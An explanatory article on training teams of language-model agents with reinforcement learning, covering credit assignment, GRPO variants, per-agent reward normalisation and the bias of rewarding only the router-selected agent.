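# Credit assignment and gradient-based training of language-model agent teams

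## How a team of language models is trained by reinforcement

A language-model agent team is a group of language models, or copies of one model, that work on a task together by passing text to one another. One copy might write a plan, another carry it out and a third check the answer. Each agent is a language model acting in a given role, with its own prompt and context. Most developers build such teams by hand, writing a prompt for each role and fixing who speaks when, and leave the models' weights alone. Developers can instead train a team by reinforcement, which means running it on many tasks, scoring the results and using the scores to adjust its members' weights. The field is young, and nearly all the work collected in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) dates from the eighteen months up to May 2026.

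In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts instead of copying example answers. When a team of models is trained this way, the central difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent, message or step contributed to a result so that each can be trained accordingly.

### The update for a single model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its weights determine how probable each next token is. The resulting probability distribution over whole outputs is the model's policy. A rollout is one complete run on a task, from prompt to reward. The reward is a number, often just 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Such a reward is called outcome-only because it depends only on the result, not on how the model reached it.

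Training tries to raise the average reward. Nobody can differentiate "the answer was correct" with respect to the weights, but the probability that the model assigned to its own output is differentiable, and policy-gradient methods work through that. After the model has produced output $o$ for prompt $q$, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$$

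where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $\alpha$ for a small step size. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in which the weights must move to make that output more likely. The advantage $A$ is a single number that scales the step: a positive one makes the output more likely next time, a negative one less likely.

REINFORCE, the oldest method of this family, uses the raw reward $R$ as $A$, which gives very noisy updates. The usual remedy is to subtract a reference value $b$, called the baseline, so that $A = R - b$. The baseline may depend on the situation but not on the action taken, and under that condition subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged (Amato, 2024, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). This is because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1 whatever the weights are,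 so the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own outputs, and multiplying it by a baseline that is the same for all those outputs still gives an average of zero. A training signal is gradient-correct if its average update equals the gradient of the expected reward, and subtracting such a baseline keeps it gradient-correct.

Rollouts are expensive, so one would like several updates from each batch. After the first update, though, the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) handles this with the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one, and maximises, averaged over tokens,

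$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20 percent if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20 percent if its advantage is negative.

PPO takes its advantages from a second network, a value model that learns to predict the reward from unfinished text and is usually about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without that network. The model answers the same question $G$ times, the answers receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

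$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Every token in answer $i$ gets this value. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. In the original experiments, which used a group size of 64, accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent.

GRPO often needs many more samples per prompt than older methods because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers in its group (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). When all the answers in a group succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the outcome (*My FAULT*, 2026). GRPO's gradient is also only approximately correct, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives some questions more weight than others.

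### A team as a cooperative game

For the formal picture of a team, researchers turned to an older field, multi-agent reinforcement learning, which grew up around game-playing programs and robots. Its standard model of cooperation has the unlovely name of decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of $n$ agents, a state of the world that none of them sees in full, a set of possible actions and observations for each agent, rules for how the state changes, and one reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ that depends on the state and on everybody's actions together. Each agent $i$ acts on its own history $h_i$ of what it has seen and done. The team's policy is therefore a product:

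$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, modelled collaboration between language models as a cooperative problem of this kind. Amato, a co-author, explains that an observation is the prompt an agent receives, an action is its complete response, the length of the game is the limit on turns, and all the agents share one reward.

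The product form has a convenient consequence. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so when one differentiates the team's log-probability with respect to agent $i$'s weights, only agent $i$'s own outputs remain:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[A \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the team's expected reward. Peshkin and colleagues showed in 2000 that when each agent follows its own gradient in this way, the agents together follow the gradient of $J$. Amato adds that this requires all the agents to learn from the same runs and update at the same time. The method is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, a point that no small change improves but that may still be poor.

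Many developers train a team with ordinary single-model methods by giving every agent the same score. Most of the multi-agent papers that Zhang collected use GRPO by default. Language-model teams don't always fit the older theory. A Dec-POMDP has a fixed number of agents, but in some language-model systems an orchestrator (the agent that divides up the work) decides during the run how many sub-agents to start.

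During training, the training program can also read every agent's transcript and the reference answer, but once training ends, each agent has only its own context. This arrangement is called centralised training for decentralised execution. Older systems used the extra information to train a central critic, a network that estimates the value of the whole team's situation and supplies a baseline for each member. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) calls such a critic resource-intensive and unstable at the scale of language models. It describes a common alternative in which the agents run together, the program normalises the team's return across a group of runs, and every agent's update uses the same advantage. Omitting the critic may hurt performance on long tasks. Amato reports a comparison in which methods with and without a critic did about equally well when tasks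 were short and rewards frequent, while a central critic did considerably better when tasks were long and rewards rare.

### One set of weights or several

A team does not need a separate model for each role. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a software framework for training teams, makes the assignment of roles to models an explicit design choice. Under full sharing, one model plays every role, and only the prompts and the position in the workflow differ. Under partial sharing, related roles share a model. Under full separation, each role has its own model. Roles can also be separated using adapters, which are small sets of extra trainable weights on top of a frozen base model (one that receives no updates). This saves memory because the team needs only one large model and a small adapter for each role. The most common type of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

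Sharing weights pools the experience of all the roles, but their updates can conflict because they change the same weights. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compared a shared adapter with separate ones for a searcher and a generator built on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but the separate ones then overtook it and their lead kept growing.

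Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, made a wider comparison across three kinds of team, two subjects (mathematics and code) and three model sizes from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Separate adapters learned faster than a shared policy and usually reached a higher peak. Much of the difference arose because the training program averaged each output's loss over that output's own tokens, so a token in a 20-token verdict would carry a hundred times the weight of a token in a 2,000-token solution. Roles with short outputs received well over an even share of the gradient, and the roles that solved the problems learned slowly. When Zeng and colleagues reweighted the roles' contributions, the shared policy learned as fast as the separate adapters and reached the same peak, but it also tended to decline afterwards, as they did. On this evidence, the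 case for separate weights is weaker than it appears from the raw scores. The small differences are also hard to trust because each combination was trained only once.

### Which step, and which member

Training even a single model raises the problem of assigning credit over time. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) illustrates this with chess, where the player learns only at the end whether it has won, and the last move was certainly not the sole cause. Language-model tasks have become long. A single piece of mathematical reasoning can exceed 10,000 tokens, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such a run fails because of one wrong tool call on the third turn, GRPO penalises the dozens of sensible turns that followed just as heavily.

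Training a team also requires assigning credit across agents, which means working out which members earned the result. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this as a separate problem that assigning credit across time does not solve. One could know which turn of a conversation decided the outcome and still not know which agent to train, because the agent that wrote the decisive message may only have been acting on bad information from another agent. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) concludes that joint training, in which two or more agents receive updates from runs where they interact, makes both problems worse, since the reward may depend on a long chain of exchanges.

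### A planner and a solver

In an invented example of GRPO with one shared reward, a team of two agents must find the final price of a 40-dollar shirt after a 25 percent discount and then a 10 percent tax. The correct answer is 33 dollars. A planner writes a one-line method, and a solver reads it and computes the price. Both agents receive 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The team makes four attempts.

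| Attempt | Plan | What the solver does | Reward | Advantage for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good: apply the discount, then the tax | Follows it and gets 33 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Good: apply the discount, then the tax | Slips in the arithmetic and gets 30.80 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Bad: subtract 10 from 25 and take 15 percent off | Disregards the plan and gets 33 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | Bad: subtract 10 from 25 and take 15 percent off | Follows it and gets 34 | 0 | −1 |

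The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each failure −1. In attempt 2 the solver failed despite a good plan, so the update makes the good plan less likely. In attempt 3 the solver succeeded despite a bad plan, so the update makes the bad plan more likely. The planner learns nothing about planning from this group, because each plan received +1 once and −1 once, and the updates cancel. If the solver had also failed in attempt 1 and succeeded in attempt 4, the rewards would have been 0, 0, 1, 1, and training would have pushed the planner towards the bad plan.

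Over many groups such accidents tend to average out, provided that good plans succeed more often than bad ones. Suppose the planner writes good and bad plans equally often, and the solver succeeds after 80 percent of good plans but only 30 percent of bad ones. The mean reward is 0.55, and good plans average 0.25 above it, a gap that training can detect. If the solver gets better at rescuing bad plans and succeeds after 78 percent of them, the gap shrinks to 0.01 while the noise in each attempt hardly changes. Training the planner would then take several hundred times as many rollouts to detect the gap equally well. The signal is still correct on average, because bad plans now barely lower this team's success rate. They would lower it much more if the planner were later paired with a weaker solver.

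The pattern also occurs in real systems. In the mathematics teams of Zeng and colleagues, outputs that were wrong or cut off halfway received a reward whenever the team's final answer was correct. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026) describes the same problem in a single model that first calls a tool and then writes a summary. Training can reinforce a failed call if a correct summary follows, and can penalise a correct call if the summary is wrong. One way to distinguish a good plan from a bad one rescued by later steps is to rerun the attempt with a different plan and see whether the result changes, though this requires more rollouts.

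Training a team this way raises two questions. The first is whether changing only the individual members' weights reliably changes what the team does as a whole, and in the intended direction. The second is what the agents learn to do when credit goes to the team's result rather than to each agent's contribution.

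## Methods for fine-tuning several models together

The most direct way to train a team is the one in the shirt example, where GRPO compares whole runs of the team and gives every agent in a run the same advantage. Liu and colleagues built MAGRPO (Multi-Agent Group Relative Policy Optimization) this way for single-turn and multi-turn tasks, and applied it to writing and coding. They preferred a shared reward because designing a separate reward for each agent would be complicated. Later work has compared MAGRPO with methods that divide credit more finely, such as C3, which replays runs to measure each agent's contribution.

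Other methods change when each agent acts, what earns a reward or which weights get updated. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes MARFT (Multi-Agent Reinforcement Fine-Tuning) as a method in which the agents act one after another, taking one turn each. Longer exchanges are harder to reward, because the value of a message may appear only in what other agents write later.

### Rewarding influence in a discussion

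In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained models to improve one another's answers through discussion. Two agents first answer a question independently. In each later turn, both read everything written so far and answer again. A verifier, a separate model trained beforehand, estimates the probability that each answer is correct.

An agent's reward for an answer depends on the verifier's score for that answer and on the scores of everything that follows. For agent $a$ at turn $t$, in a discussion with $A$ agents and $T$ turns, the reward is

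$$R_{t,a} = \frac{V(s_{t,a}) + \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t}\, \frac{1}{A}\sum_{j=1}^{A} V(s_{t',j})}{\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}}$$

where $s_{t,a}$ is the answer, $V$ is the verifier's score and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later turns count. With $\gamma = 1$ and three turns, the reward for a first answer is one third its own score, one third the agents' average score at turn 2 and one third their average score at turn 3. A wrong first answer can therefore still earn something if it helps the others get to the right one. It earns just as much if the others would have got there anyway, since the formula counts what came later and ignores what caused it.

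Park and colleagues also tried explicit bonuses. One set rewarded an agent for changing a wrong answer to a right one, and another rewarded it when the majority moved from wrong to right after its answer. Both included matching penalties for moves in the other direction. The effects were modest. A bonus for switching to a correct majority answer raised the net rate of such corrections from 17.6 to 19.2 percent. When wrong answers that helped the group earned a bonus, the measure Park and colleagues used improved by 17.2 percent in relative terms, but by only about a quarter of a percentage point in absolute terms.

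Training uses a multi-agent version of PPO with an actor-critic design. Each agent has separate trainable weights for each turn and its own value network, which supplies the baseline. A central critic would add little because every agent reads the whole discussion, but it would help more if the agents had private contexts.

Most of the experiments used Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.4 billion parameters, which Park and colleagues trained only from the second turn onwards. Untrained teams gained nothing from extra turns, even with twice the output length. Trained teams improved, even on a subject they hadn't been trained on. After training on logical inference questions, a team of three went from 67.7 percent on school mathematics at the first turn to 72.0 percent at the third, while an untrained team fell from 67.7 to 64.0. The trained models were no better than the original at answering alone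 (about 60 to 61 percent in each case), so they had learned to use the discussion rather than to do more mathematics. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the best tenth of 12,800 recorded discussions lowered accuracy at the third turn to 52.5 percent, well below the untrained team.

### Training one agent or all of them

Park and colleagues argue that training one agent by itself would not produce this kind of cooperation, and they base the argument on a simplified game. Two players choose in each turn whether to collaborate or to act independently. Acting independently pays more at first, but once there has been enough collaboration both players receive a higher reward. Suppose one player learns while the other is fixed and collaborates with probability $\pi$. In the two-turn version, the learner does best to collaborate only if

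$$\pi\,(R_{\text{syn}} - R_{\text{ind}}) \ge R_{\text{ind}} - R_{\text{col}}$$

where $R_{\text{syn}}$ is the reward after enough collaboration, $R_{\text{ind}}$ the early reward for acting independently and $R_{\text{col}}$ the early reward for collaborating. If these are 1, 0.7 and 0.5, the partner has to collaborate at least two thirds of the time. With a less cooperative partner, training correctly teaches the learner to go it alone. In versions with 10 and 20 turns, a learner tended to avoid collaboration even with partners that collaborated 50 to 70 percent of the time, whereas two players that adapted to each other collaborated far more. These players are equations, though, and the game doesn't tell us how large the effect is in language models.

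Zhao and colleagues compared separate and joint training using real language models. Their team of two agents plans a path across a ten-by-ten grid. One agent uses tools, writing and running search algorithms, and the other checks the output and decides on the moves. Using Qwen3-1.7B, they first trained each agent separately. The two agents solved 11.0 and 14.5 percent of the problems alone, and 16.0 percent together. After joint training, the team solved 96.0 percent. The experiment covers only one puzzle and one small model, but the gain is large, as we would expect from the game.

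Training only one role can still make sense if the other agents are already competent. For example, Moonshot AI trained the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 system and kept the sub-agents frozen.

### Normalising rewards separately for each agent

Giving every agent GRPO's team advantage causes problems when some agents act more often than others. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a search team in which a verifier agent decides whether the team needs more evidence, calls a search agent if it does, and finally calls an answer agent. The search agent acts in only some runs, and those may be the ones that go badly.

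Suppose a team makes eight attempts at a question and seven succeed, but the search agent acts only in the failed attempt and one successful one. The mean reward across all eight attempts is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so GRPO gives the search agent advantages of −2.65 and +0.38. These average −1.13, so the update mostly lowers the probability of the search agent's actions. Their mean square is 3.6, whereas GRPO is meant to keep it at 1.

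Feng and colleagues derived the general rule. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the reward over all the runs, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ the same quantities over the steps at which agent $k$ acted. The expected squared size of agent $k$'s gradient is then multiplied by

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

apart from a correction term that they found to be small in practice. The factor grows when an agent's runs have an unusual average or an unusual spread, and a large factor produces sudden, oversized updates. Their remedy is to normalise each agent's reward by its own statistics:

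$$A^{(k)} = \frac{R - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

In the example, the search agent's advantages become −1 and +1 and the factor becomes 1.

Per-agent normalisation fixes the size of the updates but does not solve the credit problem. In the shirt example, the planner and the solver each act once in every attempt, so their statistics equal the team's and normalising per agent changes nothing. The bad plan that the solver rescued still receives +1. Feng and colleagues list credit assignment across agents and turns among the problems they did not solve.

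Per-agent normalisation reportedly improves average accuracy over 16 attempts by 5.6 percent in mathematics and 15.2 percent in search, compared with plain GRPO. These are relative gains, equivalent to about 3 and 5 percentage points. Most of the search gain comes from one setting, a team of three separate 7-billion-parameter models. Under plain GRPO, that team learned never to call its search agent and reached 28.0 percent accuracy. It reached 43.8 percent with per-agent normalisation, and 42.9 percent with separate standard deviations alone. In the other three search settings, the gain was between 1 and 2.5 percentage points.

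The collapse seems more informative than the average gain, because a search team learned to stop searching even though every member was trained with a standard method and the correct team reward.

### Comparing outputs that answer the same prompt

GRPO also assumes that all the outputs in a group answer the same prompt. For a team, this holds only at the start. By the second turn each run has its own history, so testers in different runs see different code. If one run scores higher, its tester may simply have had better code to work with.

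Zhao and colleagues' method, AT-GRPO, therefore groups outputs by agent and turn. Whenever an agent acts, it writes four candidate outputs from the same prompt. The program scores all four at once and computes their advantages within that group. The candidate with the highest reward becomes the agent's output, and the run continues from there. Such a run needs four times as many outputs as an ordinary one.

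The method needs a score at every step, so each agent's reward is the sum of a team reward and a local one. In a team of a coder and a tester, the team reward is the share of reference tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is the pass rate of its own code, and the tester's depends on whether a known correct solution passes the tester's tests. This gives the tester some credit for good tests even when the code is bad, but someone has to design a local reward for every role, which Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid.

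AT-GRPO does not strictly follow the correct gradient. The run always continues from the best of four candidates, so agents train on better inputs than they will receive in use, when each agent writes only one output. An output's advantage also depends on the score at its own turn, so it gets no credit for helping two turns later.

The benefit of AT-GRPO's grouping varied widely by task. With Qwen3-8B and a shared policy, it raised success on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 30 percent under plain GRPO to 96 percent. On path planning, plain GRPO did slightly better, with 96 percent against 93 percent. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, the untrained team solved 17.6 percent. Training with plain GRPO lowered that to 10.3 percent, while training with AT-GRPO raised it to 18.1 percent.

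Zhao and colleagues also compared their teams with MAPoRL and MARFT, using the same base models. In these comparisons, a good workflow with a useful tool helped more than either of the earlier training methods. With Phi-3-mini on school mathematics, they list 81.0 percent for a trained MAPoRL team. Their own pair, in which one agent reasons and the other uses tools to check the result, reached 84.4 percent without training and 88.7 percent after it. With Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, MARFT training raised the base model's score from 76.8 to 78.7 percent, while the untrained pair again scored 84.4 percent and training raised it to 87.1 percent.

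### Four agents and four numbers

In November 2026 the AI company Hugging Face released *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs*, a recipe for team training by Ben Burtenshaw and Kashif Rasul. It puts the cost at about 50 dollars, for five hours on two H200 chips. The task comes from *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026). Four copies of Qwen3-0.6B share one policy, and each receives a private number from 1 to 99. The team succeeds if any member submits all four numbers in ascending order. Sorting four numbers is easy, but the agents have to learn to send their own number, read the others' messages and wait until everyone has reported.

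Jha and colleagues gave every agent the same team reward,

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25 \times \frac{\text{tokens generated}}{\text{tokens allowed}}\right)$$

where $S$ is 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it fails. A success thus earns between 0.75 and 1, with more for brevity. A failed team pays nothing for its tokens, since charging it would reward giving up early. The program runs eight separate teams on each problem, normalises their rewards as in GRPO and applies a team's advantage to every token that any of its members generated.

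In Hugging Face's run, success on the training problems rose from 6.56 to 82.34 percent over 75 updates while the tokens per attempt fell by 37.4 percent, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026). *TRL* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, reports that these success rates are averages over the first five and last five updates. It adds that the trained team solved 26 of 32 problems held back from training, so the team had not just memorised its examples. A second run, using Hugging Face's TRL training library, reached 60.9 percent on held-out problems after 50 updates.

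These figures compare the trained team with an untrained one. oaoage reports that the untrained team, given eight tries at each problem, succeeded 37.5 percent of the time and used about 103,000 tokens per problem, against about 8,000 for one try by the trained team. Comparing the team with one agent would be pointless on this task, because that agent would never see the other three numbers. 智东西 reports that Hugging Face has left the equal-budget comparison to later posts, on tasks that one agent could solve.

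Jha and colleagues trained for longer (200 updates) and reached 93 percent. Imitating successful teams reached only 35 percent. Rewarding each agent only for its own list reached 13 percent, because sending a number helps only the other agents and many agents stopped sending them. Without further training, the policy kept some of its skill in teams of eight and twelve, but it did poorly in teams of sixteen.

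### Whether training makes agents differ

When each role has its own model, the models can differ in size. Feng and colleagues kept a 7-billion-parameter verifier in their search team and moved the search and answer roles to 3-billion-parameter models, which cut the estimated cost by 41.8 percent with almost no loss of accuracy.

*MALT* (2024) is an early example of training built around roles. A generator writes a first answer, a verifier criticises it, and a refiner uses both to write the final answer. For each question, the program collects $n$ first answers, $n$ critiques of each answer and $n$ refinements of each critique, so $n = 3$ yields 27 final answers. It checks these against the correct answer, then labels each earlier step as good or bad according to the final answers it led to. These labels are used to build pairs of better and worse outputs for each role. Training first teaches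 the model to imitate good outputs, then raises the probability of the better output in each pair relative to the worse one.

The tree solves part of the planner's problem from the shirt example, because it labels a first answer using nine continuations instead of one run that may be lucky or unlucky. But the models generate the data before they are trained, so the new refiner has learned to work with the old verifier's critiques, which may differ a lot from the new verifier's.

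Joint training can make the policies for different roles diverge sharply. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the separate policies they had trained for two path-planning roles, success fell from 96 to 6 percent. The task didn't require separate policies, however, since a single shared policy, told its role by the prompt, also reached 96 percent. With Qwen3-1.7B, separate policies were one to three points better on coding, where writing programs and writing tests are quite different jobs. On one set of olympiad mathematics problems, the shared policy scored more than four points higher, perhaps because both roles there involve much the same reasoning.

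Copies with identical weights and no assigned roles can also learn to divide work. In a second task, Jha and colleagues put four copies of Qwen3-1.7B at the entrance of a maze that splits three ways at every junction. All the copies see the doors in the same order. Those that could not communicate tended to pick the same first door, and their teams did much worse when the exit was behind the third door. Copies trained with messages claimed different branches, reported dead ends and succeeded about equally often wherever the exit was. On the number task, which did not reward differences between agents, the same kind of training made them more alike, and by the end about 80 percent of teams had settled on one broadcast from each member.

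When agents divide labour, one can also end up doing all the work. Later researchers found this in ReMA, which pairs a planning agent with a reasoning agent.

### Trained teams against a single agent

A team usually generates more text than a single agent, and a single agent also does better when it can generate more. If one attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time, at least one of six independent attempts will succeed 88 percent of the time, without any cooperation. A fair comparison therefore has to give the team and the single agent the same training and the same number of tokens.

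Feng and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues matched part of this. Both trained a single agent with GRPO and compared it with trained teams, with these results in percent:

| Task and model | Single agent | Team, shared policy | Team, separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics average, Qwen3-8B (Feng and colleagues) | 56.6 | 62.3 | 60.7 |
| Search average, Qwen2.5-7B (Feng and colleagues) | 42.1 | 42.5 | 43.8 |
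| AIME 2024 competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B (Zhao and colleagues) | 18.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Path planning, Qwen3-8B (Zhao and colleagues) | 47.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench programming, Qwen3-8B (Zhao and colleagues) | 25.7 | 30.3 | 33.1 |

The scores do not account for the extra text a team can generate over several rounds. In Zhao and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the team also had a member that could run code, while the single agent reasoned unaided. Even before training, that team scored 36.6 percent on AIME, twice the single agent's score. Zhao and colleagues also let a single agent revise its work over several turns in coding and mathematics, but its performance did not improve, which suggests that more text alone would not close the gap. Park and colleagues' main results compare trained teams with untrained ones, so they do not show whether extra text explains a team's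 advantage over a single agent.

Jha and colleagues matched both budgets in their maze experiment. The single agents trained on the same problems as the team, with the same number of agent runs per update and the same token allowance per agent. A group of single agents counted as successful if any one of them found the exit. With four agents, the communicating team did better, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With six, the team was ahead by about seven percentage points, which was significant. In larger groups, at least one independent agent nearly always found the exit, so the trained team's main advantage was that it needed fewer members.

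Communication accounts for at least part of that advantage, since the four-agent team scored 19 points lower with messages switched off. The shared reward does not seem to contribute. Agents that could exchange messages but were rewarded only for reaching the exit themselves did about as well, because a teammate's report helps an agent find its own way out. The advantage also depended on training before reinforcement learning, in which both the teams and the single agents imitated demonstrations of sensible exploration. The teams' demonstrations included messages. Without this stage, neither learned much and the team had no significant advantage. Jha and colleagues trained each condition only once, so a seven-point lead could change in another run.

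## What one shared reward teaches each agent

Most of the methods above give every agent the team's score, although that score is weak evidence of how any one agent performed. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) shows what training on such a score can guarantee.

In a simple kind of team, several agents each answer the same question, a router (a program that chooses between answers) selects one answer, and only that answer gets a grade. The developer has to decide how to use that grade to train each agent. Giving it to every agent is correct on average but noisy. Giving it only to the agent whose answer was selected is less noisy, but can train the agents towards the wrong goal.

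### Why the shared reward is correct on average

Take one agent $i$ and one prompt $h$. Let $Q(a)$ be the team's average reward when agent $i$ writes output $a$, averaged over everything else that can vary, such as the other agents' outputs and the router's choice. The team's expected reward is then

$$J = \sum_a \pi_i(a \mid h)\, Q(a)$$

If agent $i$ has its own weights $\theta_i$, they affect only $\pi_i$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

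$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \sum_a \pi_i(a \mid h)\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid h)\, Q(a) = \mathbb{E}[\psi_i R]$$

where $R$ is the team's reward and $\psi_i$ is short for $\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h)$, the direction that makes agent $i$'s actual output more likely. An update of $\psi_i R$ is therefore gradient-correct. The other agents' good and bad luck enters every single update, but it averages out over many. When several roles share one set of weights, the correct update is the sum of the roles' separate terms.

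As with a single model, subtracting a baseline $b$ that ignores the agent's own output leaves this average unchanged. For a given prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}[\psi_i b] = \mathbb{E}[b]\, \mathbb{E}[\psi_i] = 0$$

The first step holds only if $b$ has the same average whatever agent $i$ writes. A baseline can therefore use the answers of agents that worked independently of agent $i$, but not text that another agent wrote after reading agent $i$'s output. In the planner-solver pair, the solver's baseline can depend on the plan, which is part of the solver's prompt, but the planner's baseline cannot depend on the solver's working, because a different plan would have led to different working.

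The baseline doesn't have to be accurate either, because a poor one only makes the updates noisier. Ben-Gal and Tong point out that their proof applies equally to a perfect critic and an untrained one, as long as the critic never sees agent $i$'s output.

### Rewarding only the selected agent

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that giving the reward only to the agent whose answer the router selected is biased, that is, not gradient-correct. They call this scheme winner-take-all.

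Suppose a team has two agents. Agent 1's answers are correct 90 percent of the time when it writes in a plain style, but only 60 percent of the time when it writes in a polished style. Agent 2's answers are correct 90 percent of the time. The router selects agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 if it is polished and 0.2 if it is plain, and otherwise uses agent 2's answer.

| Agent 1's style | Agent 1 earns under winner-take-all | Agent 2 earns | Team earns | Team's reward minus agent 2's reward alone |
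|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Polished | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.66 | −0.24 |
| Change from plain to polished | +0.30 | −0.54 | −0.24 | −0.24 |

When agent 1 writes a plain answer, it rarely wins, but the team gets a good answer either way. When it writes a polished answer, it earns much more under winner-take-all, but the team earns less because its worse answer usually displaces agent 2's. Winner-take-all therefore trains agent 1 to write polished answers, while the shared reward trains it to write plain ones. The last column subtracts 0.9, the reward the team would earn without agent 1. This baseline does not depend on agent 1's output, so the difference between the two styles is the same as under the shared reward.

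The general theorem follows from simple bookkeeping. Let $U_i$ be the reward that agent $i$ expects to collect under winner-take-all. Exactly one agent collects each reward, so the team's expected reward is the sum of all the agents' $U$ values. The bias in agent $i$'s update is then

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} U_i - \nabla_{\theta_i} J = -\nabla_{\theta_i} \sum_{j \neq i} U_j = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\psi_i \sum_{j \neq i} p_j r_j\Big]$$

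where $p_j$ is the probability that the router selects agent $j$'s answer and $r_j$ is the reward for that answer. In words, the bias equals the return that agent $i$ takes from its competitors. In the table it is 0.30 − (−0.24) = 0.54, which is exactly what agent 2 loses.

The harm from this bias depends on the router. If the router selects at random, agent $i$ can't affect the other agents' rewards, so there is no bias. If the router scores answers by their true quality and rewards are never negative, the bias makes updates towards better answers larger but does not reverse them. In the example, the bias does harm because the router scores polish as if it were quality.

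Ben-Gal and Tong also warn that winner-take-all can favour risky answers over good safe ones, but their proof shows only that an agent's reward can depend on how much its answers vary in quality, as well as on their average quality. Suppose agent 2's answers are always worth 0.5. With the router in the proof, agent 1's average reward is 0.25 if its answers are also always worth 0.5, and 0.31 if they are worth 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The team's average reward also rises by 0.06, because the router discards many of the failures, so the riskier answers here benefit the team as well as agent 1.

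Winner-take-all did worse than shared reward in each of eight small simulated systems, where Ben-Gal and Tong could compute the gradients exactly. Training closed 98.9 percent of the gap between the starting return and the best possible return with shared reward, compared with 84.8 percent with winner-take-all. They also predicted that the bias would show up in the updates of real language models, but those updates were too noisy for them to detect a difference.

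Winner-take-all rewards an agent for what it takes from its teammates. Other individual rewards can instead fail to reward an agent for what it gives them, as the own-list reward did in Jha and colleagues' number task. The shared reward counts both effects on teammates correctly.

### Where the noise comes from

Two gradient-correct signals have the same average update but may need very different amounts of data. Ben-Gal and Tong split the variance of agent $i$'s update into three parts:

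$$V_i^{\min} + \mathbb{E}\big[\bar\omega_i\,(b^\star - b)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\omega_i\, \zeta^2\big]$$

The first term is the variance that remains with the best possible baseline $b^\star$ and no other noise. It comes mainly from the variety in agent $i$'s own outputs. The second term is the variance added by using a baseline $b$ other than $b^\star$. The third comes from $\zeta$, the random variation left in the signal once every agent's answer is fixed. The weight $\omega_i$ is the squared length of $\psi_i$, and $\bar\omega_i$ is its average for the prompt.

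The plain shared reward has no baseline, so $b = 0$ and the second term is usually large. It also includes randomness from the router in the third term, because the same set of answers can receive a reward of 1 or 0 depending on which answer the router selects.

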